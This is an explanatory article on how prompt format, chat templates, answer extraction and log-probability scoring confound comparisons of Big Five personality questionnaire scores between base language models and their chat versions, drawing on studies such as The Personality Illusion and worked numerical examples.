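# How prompts, scoring and answer extraction affect personality comparisons between base and chat models

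## Base models, chat models and how each takes a personality test

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some studies compare a base model, which has been through only a first, long stage of training on text, with the chat model that its developer makes from it in a second stage to hold conversations. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), for instance, profiles the personalities of models from before and after the second stage. A difference between two such profiles can be attributed to the second stage only if both models were given the same test under the same conditions. Often they were not, because the two kinds of model take input in different formats and researchers collect their answers in different ways.

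### From base model to chat model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it to do this on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as able to play many characters, since it can predict what each of them might say. Post-training then teaches it to play one character, the helpful AI assistant. The paper lists the usual methods as further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. The result is a chat model, which many papers call an "instruct model".

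*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for running models, stresses that chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a conversation into one long text, adding special tokens and role labels to mark where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different templates. Mistral's puts markers around each user message, while Zephyr's labels each speaker. According to Hugging Face, using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse.

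The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Smaller formatting details also vary. The example conversation in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* has an empty reasoning block just before the reply. According to the guide *Chat Templates*, lm-evaluation-harness, a standard tool for testing models, drops the space between question and answer when it applies a template. The space matters because many models treat "4" and "4" with a space in front as different tokens with different probabilities.

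A base model continues text and has no conversational turns to rely on. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page from a training course, gives "The weather today is" as an example of text a base model would continue. In the documents a base model trained on, a bare question such as "Are you talkative?" might be followed by an answer, another question from the same list, or an interviewer's remark. The researcher therefore has to write text that a rating would naturally continue, which is why Lu and colleagues gave their base models unfinished sentences.

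The two formats also differ in who is speaking. "I" normally means the assistant in a chat model's reply, but in a base model's continuation it means whoever would plausibly have written the text so far, which depends on the researcher's prompt.

### The questionnaires and their scoring

Most of these studies use the Big Five, which describes personality along five broad dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. John and Srivastava (1999), in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace it to the words people use to describe themselves and each other. Psychologists began with almost 18,000 of these words from a dictionary, cut the list down, and kept finding the same five clusters in people's ratings. Each dimension sums up many narrower traits, so a high agreeableness score covers trust, cooperation and good nature.

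A Big Five questionnaire consists of Likert items, which are statements the respondent rates on an ordered scale. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items. Each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and the scale runs from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, with a scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For agreeableness, item 32 of the BFI, "is considerate and kind to almost everyone", is forward-keyed, and item 37, "is sometimes rude to others", is reverse-keyed. If a respondent rates the first 4 and the second 2 on the 1-to-5 scale, the first rating stays at 4 and the second becomes 6 − 2 = 4, so the mean is 4. Without the reversal, the mean would be 3, the midpoint of the scale, even though both answers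 indicate agreeableness. The scoring instructions of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) give the same rule as a list, in which "very inaccurate" scores 5 on a reverse-keyed item, "moderately inaccurate" scores 4, and so on down.

Questionnaires mix the two kinds of item partly to guard against careless answers. According to the notes to a 50-item IPIP scale, respondents who see similar items together, all keyed the same way, may give them all the same rating. A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one label or position, whatever the item says. Mixed keying reduces the effect of this bias on the score. Someone who marks 5 on both items above gets 5 and 1, which average to the midpoint.

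Reverse-keyed items only partly guard against a habit of agreeing, because forward-keyed items outnumber them on every BFI scale, by six on openness and by one or two on the other four. In the scoring key reprinted in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who marks 5 on everything scores about 3.2 on agreeableness. Only two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed, so the same respondent scores 4.2 on openness. A model whose only tendency is to agree would therefore look strongly open to experience.

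### One item through two pipelines

To give item 32 to a base model, the researcher writes a completion prompt, an unfinished text that the model answers by continuing it. It might read, "I see myself as someone who is considerate and kind to almost everyone. On a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), my rating is". *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) has similar templates, which list the options and then end with "Answer: I choose option".

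The model now gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher looks up the probabilities of "1" to "5". Suppose these are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Their sum, 0.50, is called the option mass. The remaining probability is spread over tokens such as "very", "somewhere" or a line break. The researcher rescales the five numbers to sum to one, then takes either the most probable option, here 4, or the expected score, which is the average of the scale values weighted by their probabilities, here 3.5. This method is called log-probability scoring because software reports the probabilities as logarithms, and it doesn't require the model to write a reply.

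To test a chat model, the researcher puts the statement in a user turn with a request such as "Please rate how well this describes you from 1 to 5", applies the chat template and lets the model write a reply. A rule or program then converts the reply into a scale value, a step called answer extraction. A reply of "4" is easy to convert, but a rule that takes the first digit would record "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would say 4" as a 1. If the model replies that an AI has no personality, it may give no rating, and the researcher must then drop the item, ask again or fill in a value. Stricter prompts reduce these problems. One prompt in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) requires the whole reply to be one of five exact phrases and states that anything else is invalid.

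The pipelines can also differ in how much of the questionnaire is in the model's context at once. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for running questionnaires on models, distinguishes three arrangements: each item in a fresh context, all items one after another in a single conversation, and the whole list in one prompt. In the second, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, which can make later answers more consistent with them. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used fresh contexts in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

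The pipelines differ for practical reasons. A base model often fails to follow format instructions, while the companies that sell access to chat models may return only text, or probabilities for only a few tokens. Serapio-García and colleagues had full access to the probabilities of Google's PaLM models, so they ranked the options directly. For the other models, where access varied, they forced the model to produce one of the permitted options. Access also determined the method in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), a study that uses models in place of human survey respondents. The researchers asked GPT-4 each question through the provider's interface. For Llama 3.1, they wrote the assistant's reply themselves, "The answer would be" plus a number, and computed the probability of that reply for each of the five numbers.

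The Llama procedure reads token probabilities inside a dialogue, which shows that researchers can choose the prompt format and the scoring rule separately. They can also give a chat model a plain completion prompt with no chat template, though this departs from the format used in its post-training.

### Three families of answer method

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, sort the ways of getting a closed answer out of a model into three families, and Kreutner and colleagues use the same division. Both groups are mainly interested in simulating human respondents, but the methods are the ones that personality researchers use. Token-probability methods read the answer from the probabilities of the options. Restricted generation has the model write an answer and permits only the listed options, through instructions and usually also through a limit on which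 tokens it can produce. Open generation lets the model write freely and classifies the text afterwards. Ahnert and colleagues implement eight variants:

| Family | Variant | How the answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | First-token probabilities | Probabilities of the options at the first token of the reply |
| | First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked |
| | Answer prefix | Probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is" |
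| Restricted generation | Restricted choice | The model writes one permitted option in a fixed data format |
| | Restricted reasoning | The model writes its reasoning first, then one permitted option |
| | Verbalized distribution | The model writes a probability for every option |
| Open generation | Open-ended classification | Free text, which the same model then assigns to one option |
| | Open-ended distribution | Free text, which the same model then turns into a probability for every option |

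The answer-prefix variant exists because a chat model may begin its reply with a phrase like "My answer is", which makes the probabilities at the first token a poor guide to the rating that follows. The variants that block other tokens prevent missing or unusable answers, but they can hide a difference between two models. When only five tokens are possible, their probabilities always add up to one, so a model that was about to write something other than a rating still returns a valid answer. Researchers can distinguish it from a model that was about to write a rating only if they also record the option mass before the block.

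Researchers can still use the same restricted-generation procedure on base and chat models, because limiting the vocabulary works whether or not a model follows instructions. Open generation suits base models poorly, because their free text may continue into the next item on the form. Ahnert and colleagues' second step also asks the model to classify its own text, which depends on following instructions.

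### Why the score difference has more than one possible cause

The apparent post-training effect is the chat model's measured score minus the base model's, whatever causes the difference. In the usual comparison, the model, the prompt (a document for the base model, a dialogue for the chat model) and the rule that turns output into a number all differ. The prompt and the scoring rule are confounds because they vary along with the model and can change the result by themselves. A researcher can't work out from the two scores alone how much of the gap comes from each.

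A confound can make post-training appear to change a model's score when it hasn't. Suppose post-training left the invented probabilities for item 32 unchanged. The researcher gives the base model its expected score, 3.5. The chat model is set to write its most probable option, which is 4. The half-point difference on the five-point scale comes entirely from scoring the two models differently.

A difference in prompts can also hide a real effect of post-training. Suppose post-training raises the rating of item 32 from 3 to 4 when both models get the same prompt. But the researcher writes the base model's completion prompt as part of a job application, where people tend to describe themselves favorably, and the base model also gives a 4. The chat model gives its 4 in dialogue, so the researcher finds no difference and reports that post-training had no effect on agreeableness.

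More data of the same kind will not fix either case. A thousand repetitions make both averages more precise, but every prompt given to the base model still includes the job application. Adding more pairs of models does not help much either if every base model goes through one pipeline and every chat model goes through the other.

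## Studies that compare base and chat models directly

*The Personality Illusion* compares six base models with the six chat models made from them. In self-reports, the chat models score higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers vary less. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models and also found that chat models score higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions.

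Two research groups therefore report a similar apparent effect of post-training. How to interpret their results depends on the statistics used to draw a single claim from thousands of ratings, as well as on any differences in prompting and scoring.

### The prompts for the six pairs

The six pairs are small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model rated the 44 items of the BFI and the items of a questionnaire on self-regulation, which is how well someone manages their thoughts, emotions and behavior in pursuit of goals. The researchers collected 27 outputs per item. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, and the system prompt, a short text that comes before the question. The system prompt was empty, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions".

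The appendix to *The Personality Illusion* prints one questionnaire prompt for base models and another for chat models, and they are almost the same. Both begin with the system prompt and ask the model to rate its agreement with a statement. They then list the five options, give the statement, and tell the model to reply with only a single number from 1 to 5. The base prompt also ends with a line that the chat prompt lacks, "My rating is", for the model to continue.

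This comparison matches base and chat models more closely than many others do, because the items, the scale and the wording of the request are the same, and both kinds of model respond with a number.

The extra line still matters because it starts the base model's answer in a way that leaves little room for anything but a number. A chat model begins its own reply, so it can much more easily start with a caveat or decline to answer. If some chat models decline to rate the less flattering items, for example, their remaining ratings will look more flattering, while the base models will have no such missing ratings.

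The shared wording also affects each kind of model differently, because to a base model "Reply with ONLY a single number" is text in a document rather than a user's request. The system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" may lead a base model to continue the text as a chatbot would, which would bring its answers closer to the chat model's.

The printed prompts contain no role markers, so the chat models may have received them inside their chat templates or as plain text. Either way, the scores can't show how much the ending or the format alone contributes.

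*The Unsampled Truth*, by Schwager, Hau and colleagues, gives some reason to take the difference in wording seriously for models of this size. It varied the personas, instructions, items and answer symbols in questionnaires for small language models, and features of the prompt frequently caused more variation than the meaning of the items did. This doesn't show that three extra words produced the shift in *The Personality Illusion*, but it does mean that nobody can assume the words had no effect.

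The number of ratings can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Twelve models, 44 BFI items and 27 outputs make 14,256 ratings, but the models form only six pairs, and 27 outputs from one model are not 27 independent observations of what post-training does. Suppose we record only whether each pair moved up or down on a trait. If post-training had no effect and each direction were equally likely, all six pairs would move the same way about 3% of the time, and at least five would do so about 22% of the time. If one pair moved the other way, the evidence for a general effect would therefore be weak, however many ratings each model gave.

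### What a coefficient of 1.48 means

To compare the two groups, the researchers standardized each trait score, so that one unit equals one standard deviation (SD), and fitted a logistic regression. This regression uses the trait scores to predict whether they came from a chat model or a base model. If p is the probability that they came from a chat model, the regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + ...

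where each z is a standardized trait score and each b is its coefficient. The left side is the log-odds of a chat model. A coefficient is the change in these log-odds when the trait is one SD higher and the other scores in the regression stay the same. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change.

| Trait | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a chat model per SD | Probability of a chat model, starting from 50% |
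|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | × 4.4 | 81% |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | × 2.1 | 68% |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | × 0.30 | 23% |

The regression gave null results for the other scores.

The openness coefficient describes how well openness separates chat models from base models. The text of the September 2025 version instead describes it as a score about 1.5 SD higher in chat models, which would be a difference between the two groups' averages.

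The two are related, but they are not equal even in the simplest case. Take a single trait, equal numbers of base and chat scores, and two bell curves of the same width. The log of the ratio between two such curves is a straight line, whose slope is the difference in means divided by the variance within each group. If d is the difference in means divided by the SD within each group, the coefficient works out as

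b = d√(1 + d²/4).

A coefficient of 1.48 then corresponds to a d of about 1.25. The gap is about 1.06 SDs of the combined scores, which are the units the regression uses. There is no fixed conversion if the regression includes more traits or the curves have different widths.

The coefficient depends heavily on how much scores vary within each group. Suppose chat models score 0.4 points higher than base models on a five-point scale. The coefficient is about 1.1 if the SD within each group is 0.4, and about 2.8 if the SD is 0.2. If every chat model scores 3.6 and every base model scores 3.5, the trait separates the groups perfectly and the coefficient grows without limit, even though the gap is only 0.1 points.

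*The Personality Illusion* also finds that chat models' answers vary less than base models' answers, and some of the openness coefficient could come from that difference in variation. A table of mean scores for each pair of base and chat models, in points on the original scale, would show the size of the personality differences much more directly than the regression does.

The coefficients are also a poor guide to which trait changed, as another experiment in the same paper shows. The researchers gave models a persona high in self-regulation, then used all six trait scores in one regression to tell the persona's answers from default answers. Self-regulation had a coefficient between 2.2 and 2.9, depending on how they wrote the persona, while conscientiousness had one between 4.2 and 4.8 and openness had one between −2.2 and −2.8. When correlated traits enter a regression together, each coefficient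 reflects what one trait adds to the prediction once the others are known, so the largest can belong to a trait closely correlated with the one the researchers set out to change.

For the same reason, a null result in a joint regression doesn't show that a trait didn't change. The paper's plotted profiles also shift toward higher self-regulation after post-training, although the table above doesn't include that trait.

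The persona experiment gives a rough sense of how strongly prompts can affect scores on these questionnaires. A persona high in agreeableness produced a coefficient of about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness, compared with 0.74 for the difference between base and chat models. These coefficients are not strictly comparable because the two regressions use different sets of scores, and a persona description is a much stronger intervention than the line "My rating is". But the experiment shows that changing the prompt, with no change in training, can produce very different self-ratings.

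### Why answers may vary less after post-training

*The Personality Illusion* gives better evidence for the direction of the change in variability than for its size. The September 2025 version has two sets of figures for the fall: 40.0% and 45.1%, and 60 to 66%. These could in principle describe the same data if the first set refers to the standard deviation and the second to the variance. A 40% fall in the standard deviation is a 64% fall in the variance (0.6² = 0.36), which is within the higher range. But a 45.1% fall in the standard deviation is a 70% fall in the variance, which is outside that range, so this explanation fits only one of the two figures. The abstract and lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still claim that post-training stabilizes self-descriptions but give no figure.

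Lower variability in a chat model's ratings may only mean that the model puts more of its probability on one answer, not that it has a more settled personality. Suppose a base model gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while the chat model gives them 0, 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 and 0. Both models answer 3 on average, and 3 is the most probable answer for both. If a researcher samples many ratings, the SD is about 1.1 for the base model and 0.3 for the chat model. A researcher who looks only at the spread would conclude that post-training made the self-description more stable, although neither the average nor the most probable answer has changed.

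A researcher can produce a milder version of this effect without any training by lowering the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which reduces the base model's SD in the example from 1.1 to about 0.8. Using the same temperature for both models is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the two distributions already differ in sharpness before the temperature is applied.

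*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a study from outside personality research, tests whether models can produce answers that follow a stated probability distribution. It measures the error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the distribution of a model's answers into the stated one. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and one when they don't overlap.

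The study's first comparison of base and chat models has the same kind of confound as the personality research, because the base model gets three worked examples before the question, while the chat model gets only the question, in its chat template. A further experiment removes this difference by keeping the prompt fixed. The researchers start from the weights of the base model Qwen2.5 and add a growing share of the difference between those weights and the chat version's, making 200 calls per task at each step. Averaged over five tasks, the distance from the requested distribution rises at every step, from 0.198 for the base weights to 0.519 at the end of the sweep.

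The problem seems to come more from using separate calls than from a lack of knowledge. When the researchers ask for a list of 20 draws in a single reply, the chat model comes within 0.10 of the target on all five tasks, and the base model does so on three. Personality researchers normally collect repeated ratings in separate calls, where the chat model does worse.

The distance from the target distribution does not directly measure peakedness, because a distribution can miss its target without being too narrow. Drawing from a stated distribution is also a different task from rating oneself. Still, the experiment shows that post-training can change the spread of repeated answers to the same prompt on tasks unrelated to personality. It is therefore risky to attribute a smaller spread on the BFI to character. Peaked distributions can also change the scores themselves, depending on the scoring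 rule.

The spread in the 27 outputs comes partly from sampling the same prompt repeatedly and partly from changing the system prompt, and it would help to know how much comes from each. A more peaked distribution reduces the first kind of variation almost by definition. If chat models kept the same average rating across all three system prompts while base models did not, that would be better evidence of a stable self-description, because the rating would not have changed with the wording.

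*The Personality Illusion* reports one more change, which is that traits correlate with each other more strongly after post-training, in ways that resemble human data. Noise could account for part of this too. Random error in two scores weakens the correlation between them, according to a standard formula in psychological testing:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

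Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't random error. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.6 and both scores have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.30. With reliabilities of 0.9, it is 0.54. A chat model that answers less erratically than its base model would therefore appear to have a more organized personality, even if the true correlations between its traits were the same.

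### Whether several traits move or only one

Zierahn and colleagues give reason to doubt that higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism are three separate findings. They first judged the content validity of five Big Five inventories (how well the items fit what they are supposed to measure), then gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families. The answers did not reproduce the five-factor structure found in people. Four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

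Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance. When trait scores are this closely correlated, a model whose score rises on one trait will nearly always shift on the others, and a researcher who tests each trait separately will count one change several times. Zierahn and colleagues' comparison of base and chat versions is consistent with this, since it reports a systematic shift toward socially desirable traits. The simplest explanation for both studies' results is that chat models choose the answer that makes a better impression, whichever trait the item measures. Post-training may change how a model presents itself, or the shift could partly be a response bias.

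This also calls for a different reading of the stronger correlations in *The Personality Illusion*, which treats them as a move toward the human pattern. In people, the Big Five are related but distinct, and correlations above 0.9 are much stronger than that pattern. The study of 244 models deserves more weight on this question than a comparison of twelve. Post-training may make the trait scores so strongly correlated that the questionnaire can barely distinguish the traits.

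Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models account for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This limits how large the effect of post-training can be, because any general difference between base and chat models adds to the variance between models, but the limit is looser than the 3% figure may suggest. If half of the models were base models, half were chat models, and nothing else distinguished them, the between-model variance would be a quarter of the squared gap between the two groups. A gap of about 0.35 SD of the total scores would then produce the 3%. If only one model in ten were a base model, the gap could be as large as 0.58 SD.

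These are upper limits on the overall shift, and they don't necessarily apply to each trait. If agreeableness rises and neuroticism falls by the same amount, the two changes cancel when an analysis averages over traits without first reversing neuroticism scores. The 3% figure is a share of all the variation in scores, while the coefficient of 1.48 describes how well openness separates two small groups of models, so the two results aren't directly comparable and can both be true.

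The same item may also have a different meaning for a base model than for a chat model. In Zierahn and colleagues' assessment, Big Five items written for people did not reach sufficient content validity for language models, while items adapted for models could. The item "I am the life of the party", which Serapio-García and colleagues use as an example, shows why. A base model can continue the text as a person who goes to parties, but a chat model that answers as an AI has to reinterpret the statement, perhaps as a claim about how lively its conversation is.

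Adapted items reduce this problem for chat models but could make it worse for base models if the new wording mentions AI or users and so changes what kind of speaker the text suggests. The shift that Zierahn and colleagues found is evidence about post-training only to the extent that their base and chat models received equivalent prompts and the same scoring.

Even if a well-controlled comparison showed that post-training raises self-rated agreeableness, that would be weak grounds for expecting a chat model to behave more agreeably. *The Personality Illusion* gives chat models both questionnaires and behavioral tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and moral dilemmas in which a user pushes for the opposite answer. It then tests whether each trait relates to behavior in the direction that human studies would predict. Across the six trait scores, the relation has the expected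 direction in 45% to 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

### An earlier comparison with shared prompts and scoring

The 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues holds more constant than the newer comparisons, but the researchers had a different question: whether personality tests give consistent and meaningful results on language models at all. Their 18 models include Google's base model PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further to follow written instructions.

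The researchers built each prompt from interchangeable parts. It opens with an instruction to respond in a way that matches one of 50 short biographies, such as that of a person who works in an animal shelter. The prompt then gives an instruction to rate a statement, the statement, and the answer options, which may be labeled with numbers or letters. Combining these parts gives 1,250 versions of the test, or 25 wordings for each biography. The researchers treated each version as a separate respondent.

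The researchers used log-probabilities to score all the PaLM models on the same items, so refusals and faulty answer extraction can't create a difference between the base model's scores and the instruction-tuned model's.

The researchers then measure reliability in several ways, of which the best known is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

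Alpha is high when scores on a scale's items rise and fall together across respondents. Someone who strongly agrees with "I see myself as someone who is talkative" should tend to disagree with a statement about being quiet, and reverse scoring turns that disagreement into another high score. Without this pattern, the variance of the total score is little more than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is close to zero.

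The study also tests validity, because consistency alone is not enough. For example, extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should correlate strongly with extraversion on the BFI and much less with agreeableness. The study requires these two kinds of correlation to differ by at least 0.40 on average. It also compares the scores with those from 11 other psychological tests to see whether the relations match those found in people.

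Evidence of reliability and validity was stronger for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones. This difference in measurement quality can distort comparisons that subtract a base model's score from a chat model's. If a base model spreads its probability almost evenly over the five options, its expected score will be close to 3 on every item, and therefore on every trait. A chat model with any consistent pattern of answers will then appear to have moved away from the middle. A researcher might report that post-training made the model more agreeable, even though the base model had no measurable level of agreeableness.

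Using the same prompts doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, either, because "Respond in a way that matches this description" is an instruction, and instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions. A base model may do worse because it ignores the biography. If so, the 1,250 versions no longer act as different respondents, and the remaining variation comes mostly from wording. Low reliability would then reflect how the researchers asked the questions. The same base model might answer more consistently if the biography appeared in an ordinary document, such as an interview with the person it describes.

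Serapio-García and colleagues find that some models, with some prompts, keep the five traits sufficiently distinct, whereas Zierahn and colleagues find that four of them merge. These results are easier to reconcile given what each study treats as a respondent. In the earlier study, most of the variation comes from one model answering as many different people, while Zierahn and colleagues look for differences among 244 models. A model can imitate both a quiet, careful person and a talkative, careless one quite well, yet differ very little from other models when it describes itself. The earlier study is therefore good evidence that instruction tuning makes a model easier to test by questionnaire, but it provides little evidence about the default personality that a comparison of base and chat models is supposed to reveal.

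### What each comparison held constant

The experiment on stated distributions does not measure personality, but the table includes it because it uses the same prompt for the base and chat models.

| Study | Models | Questionnaire | Prompt and scoring | Result after post-training | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Personality Illusion* | Six base models and their six chat versions | BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire | Same request for a number, but the base prompt ends "My rating is"; 27 outputs per item | Higher openness and agreeableness, lower neuroticism, less variation | Items, scale, wording of the request and system prompts, but not the ending |
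| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models from 49 families, including base and chat versions | The best of five Big Five inventories | Items adapted for language models | Shift toward socially desirable traits | Inventory |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | PaLM and Flan-PaLM, among 18 models | IPIP-NEO and BFI | 1,250 combinations of biography and wording; ranked log-probabilities of the options | More reliable and valid scores | Items, prompts and, for the PaLM models, scoring rule |
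| *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* | Qwen2.5, from base weights toward chat weights | None; five tasks with a stated distribution | One fixed prompt per task, 200 calls at each step | Answers further from the requested distribution | Tasks, prompts and number of calls |

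## Experiments on turning token probabilities into scores

Log-probability scoring, which Serapio-García and colleagues used for PaLM and Flan-PaLM, prevents refusals and answer extraction errors from affecting a comparison. Researchers still have to make several choices, however, and can report different effects of post-training from the same token probabilities.

### From probabilities to a score

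If P(k) is the probability that the next token is the digit k, the option mass for a rating from 1 to 5 is

M = P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) + P(5).

The rescaled probabilities are

pₖ = P(k) / M.

The expected score is

R = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅,

and the most likely option is the k with the largest pₖ.

"4" with a space in front and "4" without one are different tokens, so calculating P(k) requires adding the probabilities of both. Ansari (2026) does this in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of which numbers models pick when asked for a random one. Counting only one of the tokens gives a plausible but wrong result, and the error isn't visible in the output.

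Adding up the probabilities of an option's different spellings can also make the top-scoring option differ from the one the model would write. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of one option with two spellings at 0.25 each and another with a single spelling at 0.40. The scoring rule chooses the first option, with a total of 0.50, but a model that always writes its most probable token would write the second.

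Researchers using a company's interface may not see the probability of every digit. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a questionnaire rated from 0 to 5, but OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. The researchers gave any missing digit the smallest probability on that list. A missing digit can't be more probable than that, so this method makes the distribution look slightly flatter than it is.

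### What the option mass reveals

Qwen3-0.6B has an extremely low option mass with its default chat template, because it starts by opening a block of reasoning. Ansari found that the marker opening this block has a probability of 0.99965, while the total probability of a valid number at that position is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing each number's probability by this total would still give a complete distribution, but it would describe outputs that the model almost never produces at that position. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template before measuring.

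Researchers therefore set a minimum option mass. Ansari's main analyses require 0.10, while Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, require 0.20. Wu and Shi asked Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, to rate a whistleblower's possible motives from 1 to 6. In their preliminary checks, the option mass was 1.00 for the chat model and between 0.73 and 0.91 for the base model, even with four example ratings for the base model to imitate.

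Chat models can fail this test too. In one version of Wu and Shi's scenario, with an explicit statement that the whistleblower wanted to protect patients, the chat model had an option mass of zero on all 600 prompts, although it had produced digits for nearly identical texts.

An option mass below one leaves room for error in the score. Suppose the rest of the probability belongs to replies that would eventually reach a rating, such as "definitely a 5". The average rating over all replies then lies somewhere between

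MR + (1 − M) and MR + 5(1 − M).

The invented item in the first section has an option mass of 0.50 and an expected score of 3.5, so its range runs from 2.25 to 4.25. On Wu and Shi's six-point scale, the range is 1.35 points wide at a mass of 0.73 and zero at a mass of 1.00. The true average is unlikely to lie at either end of the range, but a base model's score can be much less certain than a chat model's even when both come from exact probabilities.

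### Expected score or most likely option

Suppose a base model and its chat model both have an option mass of one and give the following invented probabilities for an agreeableness item. The two middle rows show the base model's probabilities raised to a power and rescaled.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Most likely option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | .15 | .18 | .20 | .27 | .20 | 3.19 | 4 |
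| Base model, fourth power | .05 | .10 | .16 | .53 | .16 | 3.64 | 4 |
| Base model, seventh power | .01 | .04 | .09 | .76 | .09 | 3.87 | 4 |
| Chat model | .01 | .03 | .06 | .75 | .15 | 4.00 | 4 |

By expected score, post-training raised the rating by 0.81 points. By most likely option, it had no effect.

Raising the probabilities to the fourth power is the same as setting the temperature to 0.25, and it keeps the options in the same order of probability. This sharpening raises the expected score from 3.19 to 3.64, which is over half of the apparent effect. The seventh power makes the base model's peak about as high as the chat model's and accounts for 84% of the effect. The remaining 0.13 points come from a change in the order of the options. The base model gives 3 and 5 equal probability, whereas the chat model gives 5 a higher probability than 3.

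The expected scores of 3.19 and 4.00 are correct, since sampling many ratings from each model would produce those averages. But it would be a mistake to report that post-training made the model's self-description more agreeable, because most of the change comes from the model putting more probability on an answer it already favored.

Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items doesn't solve this. If the base model leans toward 4 on "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and toward 2 on "is sometimes rude to others", sharpening raises the first expected score and lowers the second. Reverse scoring turns the second change into an increase, so both items add to the apparent rise in agreeableness.

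Taking the most likely option as the score avoids the problem, but then a tiny change in the probabilities can move the score by a whole point. If 0.04 of the base model's probability moved from 4 to 3, the expected score would drop only from 3.19 to 3.15, but the most likely option would drop from 4 to 3. Base models have flatter distributions and therefore more near-ties, so the rule is least stable for them. Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, always taking the most probable token. The two runs gave the same number in 117 of 125 cases, and the other eight were near-ties that rounding could decide.

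Using only the most likely option also loses information. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares ways of reading 32,000 ratings from 0 to 9 that eight models gave during conversations. The most probable digit took only a few values. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, was 0.53 to 1.06 bits depending on the concept rated, while ten equally common digits would give 3.32 bits. The expected digit varied more and correlated better with a separate measurement of the models' internal activity. This is a good reason to keep the expected score, if the researcher also checks how much of any difference in scores comes from sharpening.

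### Whether post-training makes answers more peaked

The invented example matters mainly if post-training changes the shape of real distributions. Ansari tested this on a task where no answer is better than another. Each model was asked for a random integer within a range, and Ansari computed the probability of every number instead of sampling replies. In all 15 pairs of base and chat models, the chat model's distribution was further from uniform than the base model's.

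For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B had a total variation distance of 0.135 from an even spread, while the chat version's distance was 0.966, almost the maximum. The chat version gave the number 17 a probability of more than 0.999. SmolLM2-1.7B's distance changed least, from 0.145 in the base version to 0.260 in the chat version.

The comparison is fairly well controlled, because Ansari began the chat model's reply with "Answer: " so that both kinds of model had to produce the number at the same point. The prompts still differed, since each base model saw two worked examples with different answers. Those examples may have encouraged a wider spread, but some gaps are so large that the examples alone seem unlikely to explain them.

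Sharpening describes only part of the change. In 12 of the 15 pairs, post-training changed which number was most probable, which raising probabilities to a power cannot do. Many of the base distributions were so flat that the top number was barely ahead of the others. When a base model only slightly favors one answer, its chat model may strongly favor another.

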